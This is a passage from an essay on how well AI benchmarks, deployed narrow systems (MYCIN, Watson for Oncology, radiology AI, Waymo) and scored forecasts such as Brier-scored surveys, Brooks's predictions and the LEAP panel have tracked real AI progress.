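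Saturation times look shorter for recent tests partly because the slower tests haven't been saturated yet. A test from March 2026 can count as saturated in December 2026 only if models saturated it within nine months. The sample is also skewed toward famous tests, because a test attracts attention when a well-known model suddenly passes it. Prize money and publicity then draw more effort to the same few tests.

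Some of the acceleration is probably real, since the makers designed each version of ARC-AGI to be harder for AI than the one before, yet AI beat each one faster. But a computer can mark every test in the table, so we can infer little from the times about work whose quality is hard to score.

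## Systems in use that stayed narrow

Companies and hospitals have long tried to use AI for work that computers cannot grade, such as treating an infection or choosing a cancer drug. Some of these systems had done very well on tests, but people who doubted that they could do other work, or even the whole job, were often right.

### MYCIN, XCON and hand-written expertise

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Systems* reproduces one of its rules, which in plain English is:

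> If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* defines as a number from −1 to +1 that sets the strength of an inference. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors $C_1$ and $C_2$, MYCIN combined them as

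$$C = C_1 + C_2(1 - C_1)$$

A second rule with a certainty factor of 0.5 would raise MYCIN's certainty in a conclusion from 0.6 to 0.8. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules whose conclusions could identify one, then asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

In a 1979 trial, eight specialists rated treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had prescribed them. They accepted 65% of the treatments from MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, and 42.5% to 62.5% of those from each of five Stanford faculty members. But no hospital put MYCIN into routine use.

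McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't detect their own limits. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but without treatment for the diarrhoea the patient would probably die long before that. MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but not death. It also couldn't compare patients, so it would have been difficult to modify it to learn from experience.

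MYCIN's method could be used more widely than MYCIN itself. Its makers removed the medical rules and reused the remaining program, EMYCIN, for tasks such as interpreting lung tests and advising structural engineers. Specialists had to supply a new set of rules for each use, so MYCIN's rules about infections didn't help with anything else.

XCON was a commercial success. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (a different McDermott from the one who wrote about Deep Blue) designed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in many combinations of parts. XCON worked forwards from a customer's order, applying whichever rules matched. For example, if a cabinet needed a power supply and had room for one, and the voltage and frequency were known, XCON added a suitable supply to the order. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with estimated savings of $25 million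 a year. But the company kept changing its products, so around 1987 engineers had to change about half of XCON's 6,200 rules every year.

McCarthy was right about these programs and about the method of writing rules by hand, which still works well for tasks such as calculating tax but never led to a general system. Language models can explain that a cholera patient needs fluids urgently, although nobody wrote a rule for it.

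### Watson after the quiz

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues cover almost any subject. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that the program could split a clue in two and look for a word that answered both halves. For example, "rapscallion" answered a sample clue asking for an archaic term for a mischievous child that can also mean a rogue. Watson generated many candidate answers and searched for evidence for each one. It scored this evidence with more than 100 separate methods (IBM Research slides, 2010), used machine learning to combine the scores into one confidence level, and pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough.

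A system can be much more accurate if it can choose which clues to attempt. Ferrucci and colleagues describe a system that can answer 40% of the clues correctly. If it could judge perfectly which of its answers were likely to be right and attempted only half of the clues, it would get 80% of those right. IBM aimed for a system that could attempt about 70% of the clues with more than 80% accuracy. IBM and the show's producers also agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound and clues that the host had to explain.

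The day after Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM advertised that it was exploring uses for the system in health care, finance, law and academia. David Ferrucci, who had led the project, warned colleagues that Watson was built to predict quiz answers and might fail a second-grade reading test, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021). His team had been more optimistic in its paper, which called the design "extensible" and named health care as a possible use. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with narrow tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. He recalled being told that he "didn't understand," and IBM started with cancer instead.

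Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* presents the results of a 2017 investigation of the main product, Watson for Oncology, by the medical news site STAT. Doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, decided what the system should recommend, although IBM had promoted it as able to find new approaches in huge amounts of data. It searched the medical literature only for material to support the doctors' choices, and it did not learn from whether patients lived or died. After almost six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer. When the treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer changed within a week, the trainers could not update it quickly.

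No independent study had tested whether Watson for Oncology helped patients. Most of the research measured how often it agreed with doctors, and agreement ranged from about 33% in an unpublished Danish study to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that it could repeat what doctors already did. In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents that mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed and that the hospital's doctors and IBM had trained the system on hypothetical cases. It also reported that IBM disputed the account as inaccurate and out of date.

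Ferrucci's warning about the system was correct. But Watson for Oncology is weak evidence about the method that won the quiz, because its recommendations came from doctors. A separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was a better test, since it required Watson to read patients' records. Watson had difficulty with doctors' notes, and it lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its records system. Lohr reports that MD Anderson ended the project after spending $62 million over four years. IBM later dropped Watson for Oncology too, though some of Watson's language technology remained in use in customer service tools.

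Language models have since done part of what IBM promised. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose software checked their decisions with a language model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without this check. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the clinics provided basic care, which is easier than choosing cancer treatments.

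### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

The ten years have just ended, and hospitals still want more radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he was right about the direction but not the timing.

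The retreat matters because analysing images is only part of a radiologist's job. In one study, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also choose scans, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Hinton's critics were right that skill at reading scans would not carry over to these other tasks.

Even the reading often failed to carry over from one hospital to another. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The probability that it would score a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it was 93% for new X-rays from the same two systems, but 82% for X-rays from a third. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the X-rays from one of the original systems and 1% of those from the other. The researchers found that a network could tell which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9%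 of the time, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital. This is a documented case of the mistake in Dreyfus's story about tanks and sunny weather.

AI is common in radiology. By 2025 the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, most of which do one job, such as flagging a possible stroke. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a program rated the cancer risk of each mammogram. One radiologist read those rated low-risk, and two read the rest. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the usual arrangement, in which two of them read every mammogram.

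Each of these products is narrow, but the same method works for many kinds of scan if someone trains a network for each. Language models may eventually replace the separate products, but in September 2025 the best one correctly diagnosed only 30% of a set of difficult cases, compared with 83% for radiologists. A newer model reached 51% two months later, though no method has yet taken over radiologists' whole job.

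### Driving, one area at a time

In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could not do. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows. By 2010, Google's experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over.

Optimists then made the opposite mistake and expected self-driving cars too soon. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would experience them within five years. In 2017 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, did offer rides to selected people near Phoenix, but usually with an employee at the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none in 2020.

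Waymo's robotaxi service reached 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could book a ride. Later that month, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

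The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. The cars had six collisions per million miles, counting even minor contact. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

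These cars are narrower than human drivers. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in Denver on the day they arrive, whereas Waymo maps and tests each area before it opens. People were therefore right to doubt that a car could soon drive anywhere. But Levy and Murnane's example was wrong about what the field could achieve. Engineers made progress without a sudden change of method, by combining detailed maps, hand-written rules and trained networks, and relying more on the networks over time.

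### Uneven results inside an AI company

Language models cover far more tasks than any of these systems, but their reliability varies widely from one task to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examines how well the company's own coding agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools) do research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

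A likely explanation for this difference is that training runs fail in familiar ways and leave clear signs in the data, whereas serving code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. Task length doesn't explain it well, because in October the agents completed 35% of all tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a higher rate than for serving code in general.

The same agents are also improving quickly. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers complain about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", or careless machine-made work, but one of them had "no confidence" of keeping an edge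 over the agents in ideas.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which judgement was also the weak point. The researchers gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. When automated reviews found problems, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

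Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known sceptics about rapid self-improvement in AI. Better software around the models might fix some of these failures, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Still, as in OpenAI's results, the agents did worse where success was harder to check.

### Why good test scores don't guarantee reliable work

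A test contains few rare cases, but a system in daily use meets them constantly. Suppose a car has a probability $r$ of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer was about 275 million miles without a death, so even a thousand-hour driving test would be far too short. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California last quarter, and at that rate 275 million miles would take just over two years.

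The same accuracy also produces a larger share of false alarms when cancer is rare. If a program catches 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy scans, 90% of its alarms are correct in a test where half the scans show cancer. In screening, where only five women in 1,000 might have cancer, the same program raises about 104 alarms per 1,000 women, and only four or five are correct. A doctor then has to check about 23 alarms to find each cancer.

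Quiz questions and cancer treatment also differ in the feedback they provide. A quiz host says at once whether an answer is right, so IBM could tune Watson on thousands of old clues. An oncologist may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and never learns what another treatment would have done. Without that information, IBM's trainers relied on doctors' preferences. An agent faces the same difficulty when judging whether a research direction is promising.

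Errors also do more harm outside a test. A wrong answer on *Jeopardy!* cost Watson some prize money, and it could avoid that risk by not pressing the buzzer. A self-driving car in traffic has no such safe option, since even stopping can be dangerous. A system that is right 95% of the time may therefore be excellent for drafting emails but useless for prescribing drugs, unless a person can easily check its work.

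Somebody also has to take responsibility for the errors. US law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, however accurate the software becomes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reviewing the images, and the program's maker accepted liability for its mistakes. Few companies have accepted liability for software that makes harder diagnoses.

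How quickly a system is adopted doesn't prove how capable it is. MYCIN did at least as well as specialists in its trial, but a consultation took about half an hour of typing, and doctors disagreed about whether they could trust a program that couldn't detect when a case was outside its competence. Laws, habits and old computer systems can also delay the adoption of a capable program for years. Watson for Oncology, by contrast, was adopted quickly. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it before any independent study had tested it.

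## Forecasts that were collected and scored

People usually remember a prediction about AI because somebody quoted it later, often to mock it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven forecasts, which it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". It had settled five of them by September 2026, and only one was right, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Judging by this list, experts expect far too much of AI.

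But three years before that medal, researchers had asked a group of experts and skilled forecasters how likely it was, and the typical answer was below 10%. Those forecasts were far too low, yet hardly anyone quotes them. Researchers who collect forecasts before the outcome keep the dull answers along with the bold ones. They also fix the wording and the deadline, so nobody can change them later. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) warns that people misremember their own failed predictions as correct, and advises judging a prediction only by what the forecaster wrote at the time.

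### The Brier score

When forecasters state probabilities, the usual way to grade them is the *Brier score*, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. For $N$ yes-or-no questions it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

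In 2022, *superforecasters*, forecasters with proven records of accuracy, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Scored by squared error, where lower is better, the superforecasters got (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts got about 0.84. If no AI had managed it, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007. Lowering a forecast from 8.6% to 2.3% therefore improves the score very slightly if AI fails, but worsens it much more if AI succeeds.

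You also get the best expected score by reporting the probability you actually believe. If you believe an event has a 70% chance and say 70%, your expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If you say 100% instead, your expected score is 0.30, which is worse.

The result of a single question is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Averages can also mislead if most of the questions are easy. A forecaster could make 1,000 forecasts at 99% confidence, of which 990 are trivial and correct and ten are important and wrong. That forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, with an average score of about 0.01, but nobody should trust their next important forecast. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, leaves near-certainties out of the count for this reason.

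### Predictions gathered afterwards

Most old predictions about AI came without probabilities. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, searched for AI predictions published between 1950 and 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong and colleagues found little agreement among the dates. Even without those after 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 years for non-experts', so experts agreed with each other about as little as non-experts did. Over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those still open, which is a bad sign for the open ones. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both say "in about twenty years", they are probably relying more on what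 sounds reasonable than on the state of the research.

These people had chosen to publish a prediction, and they may not have been typical of their field. Armstrong and colleagues see a hint of this in the 1972 survey of computer scientists, in which the largest group of respondents was also the most cautious.

They also explain why expertise helped so little. Psychologists have found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when the task repeats, when what they are judging stays the same, when they can break the problem into parts, and above all when they quickly find out whether they were right. People predicting the arrival of human-level AI had almost none of these advantages, and because it had never happened, they could not learn from earlier mistakes.

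Even a sensible way of choosing between experts can fail. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed a summer of research at Dartmouth College, the event that gave AI its name. They expected ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues judge that this was the most credible forecast available, since the four men had built computers and broken the problem into parts, but it was very wrong. Ten years later Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, made a much more accurate forecast.

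The same paper separates progress by *grind*, which comes from applying more work and resources, from progress by *insight*, which needs an unexpected idea. Engineers made computer chips faster at a fairly steady rate for decades through grind. The paper's example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can predict when that will happen. The paper argued that if building AI was like proving the hypothesis, forecasts of AI's arrival would be much less reliable.

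Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis came twelve years later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. Hardly anyone had forecast that date, so the example still shows how hard it is to predict an insight. But the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written by hand, so enough laborious work by a machine can apparently help produce results that used to require insight alone. If that holds for other problems, forecasters may be able to predict some discoveries from the growth in computing.

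Arguments from principle are harder to score, but Armstrong and colleagues try to derive testable predictions from them. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that machines cannot equal minds, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a true statement, its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove. This argument does not rule out a machine doing any particular task. Armstrong and colleagues derive a weaker prediction from it, which Lucas might say he never made, that advanced AIs will have trouble with self-reference. Language models discuss self-referential sentences, including Gödel's, about as easily as other topics in logic, so this prediction has not held up.

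### Brooks, Zitron and Kurzweil

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his predictions easier to check by dating them and promising to review them every year until 2050. He published them on 1 January 2018 in tables covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space flight. He put most in the form "no earlier than" a certain year or "by" a certain year. He marked others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

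In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his 2018 predictions "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic in 2018. Later in the year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more ahead of their dates, which left 19 open. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, so he is almost certain to be right. He had also predicted that no robot before 2028 would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He has yet to see a reliable demonstration of even one such task.

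Brooks's record is impressive, but the format of his predictions favours him. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes too soon. Brooks predicted that people would be on Mars, using supplies landed there in advance, no earlier than 2032. He now calls that date wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark the prediction "not wrong", and he could do so even if nobody ever went.

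Brooks also scores his own predictions. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between places of their choice in a major US city before 2032. Waymo's service seems to do that, but Brooks put such cases in a new category, "hemming and hawing", because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. A stricter judge would call the prediction wrong. He was similarly generous about his prediction that AI's "next big thing" beyond *deep learning*, the use of neural networks with many layers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as a success, although they are themselves deep learning.

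Luu graded the predictions of Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. To avoid picking only the failures, Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions and then read the original posts. Luu removed claims that nobody could check and those that could hardly fail, such as that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Most of the rest were wrong. In 2024, for example, Zitron argued that models' false statements were already as rare as they would ever be, implying that AI would not improve beyond that year's level. He also called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

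Luu treats language like this as near-certainty, which would give Zitron a very poor Brier score. Zitron gave no numbers, so this reading is a guess, and Luu also expects the review to contain some errors. But the failures are clear enough without a score. Zitron later wrote that attaching dates to his predictions wasn't very useful, and Luu found that Zitron then made more open-ended claims, which nobody can grade.

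The futurist Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, did no better when Luu scored him. His supporters credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and found only 7% were right. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions from a 1999 book and thought the results surprisingly good, though much worse than Kurzweil's own scores. A prediction such as "most people use computers this way" can be right or wrong depending on how strictly one reads it. This leaves plenty of room for judges, who already know the outcome and often the predictor, to be generous or harsh.

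### Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. For each of 32 milestones, they asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching it.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the median answers and found no bias in either direction. Six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected, and six had come later or were overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure it would have done by then.

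By late 2026 this balance looks less convincing, at least in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast for AI proving new theorems as hard as those in top journals was 2066, and AI systems did it about 40 years sooner. The full survey question also asked that they do it routinely and choose the theorems themselves, so a strict judge might not consider it met yet, but it surely will be long before 2066. The median for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, was 2051, which also looks far too late now that several AI systems have got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad.

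Some forecasts were also wrong in the other direction. The researchers had expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, and neither had happened when Alexander wrote. But those forecasts were then only a few years off, and counting errors gives a two-year miss the same weight as a 40-year one. The pattern also fits *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. The researchers apparently expected folding laundry to be easier than proving theorems for machines, as it is for people.

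Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time nine milestones came early and none came on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had put between four and ten years away.

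Alexander suspects that the researchers did not have a detailed picture of the future in mind. In both surveys they placed easy-sounding tasks a few years off and hard-sounding ones decades off. If everyone always says "six years" and the event happens in 2023, forecasts made in 2016 will look much better than forecasts made in 2022. The survey results partly support this explanation, because the typical predicted date moved back by three years over the six years between surveys. It would not have moved if the researchers had stuck to their original dates.

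The wording of a question also changed the answers. In 2016, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. Neither year alone represents the experts' view, since the change in wording moved the median by 77 years.

### Tournaments with scores

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed a contest with prize money on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the contest's 111 questions had clear answers.

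Many of the questions had numerical answers, such as the best score on a benchmark, and the forecasters gave a probability for every possible value. To test for bias, Prieto calculated the share of the probability that lay below the true value. If that share is usually high, the forecasts were too low, and vice versa. An unbiased group's shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Across all the questions, the forecasters' errors cancelled out. They expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies. One explanation is that AI was improving quickly at well-defined tasks while its effects elsewhere lagged behind. Prieto doubts that the measures other than benchmarks are good enough to support this. For instance, the computing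 questions were partly about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

The forecasts were not especially good, despite the prize money. Prieto used a *logarithmic score*, which rises with the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole range would score zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, though the AI questions may have been harder.

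The forecasts of Olympiad gold come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. They discussed their forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
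|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. All four failures depended on language models improving faster than expected, so someone who misjudged that one trend would have gotten all four wrong.

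The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, and they overestimated progress in both clean hydrogen and carbon removal. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the total was about 10,000. A new language model reaches millions of users as soon as its maker releases it, while carbon capture expands only as companies build more plants.

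Across the 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

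The organisers had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views about the long-term risks to humanity to trust, but it didn't, because people at every level of accuracy held much the same range of views.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better on a shorter horizon. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians with the results:

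| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
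| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though they were least accurate on hacking. Some people thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because this would draw attention to the danger. The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected the public to be about three times as worried about AI as it was. Their starting figure for revenue was a few months old, but this explains only part of the underestimate.

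Most of the 421 respondents had heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or social media account, and they expected very fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected this sooner were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest current project of this kind, which puts new questions every month to more than 330 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, about 60 superforecasters, and a sample of the public. Most of the forecasts can't be scored until 2027 or later, but some already look too cautious. About 23% of the experts expected FrontierMath to be saturated by the end of 2030, but its hardest tier already is.

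In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts and 58 superforecasters among those who took part. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 20.4%, and the superforecasters' was 20.5%. A year later, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases (Freiberger, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

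The panel's organisers still can't mark the question "yes". In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication. Because of this delay, Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The delay may also explain some of the panel's caution about 2030, in which case its 20% overstates how much the experts doubted AI's mathematical ability.

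Mayland was more confident than the others mainly because Demis Hassabis had said early in 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis's estimate was nearly right for the field as a whole, though OpenAI reached a solution first.

Another forecast was nearly reached before the survey closed. The research organisation METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, in terms of how long a skilled person would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

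The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the expert's middle estimate for the year of agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065. Forecasts of what a panel will agree on are easy to misreport as direct forecasts about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* made this mistake with a question of the same type and had to be revised after readers noticed.

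The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters' results from 2024. The superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the experts by 2030. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that many of the questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. It adds that with many AI systems trying every two weeks, one might win by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable.

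By July 2026 AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test, according to Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He retracts his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had thought them poor at producing original insights, but changed his mind when they began to solve open mathematical problems. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest against people.

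### Ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026 the author of the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, the author chose one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20% chance. A score in August gave these results:

| Area | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
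| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

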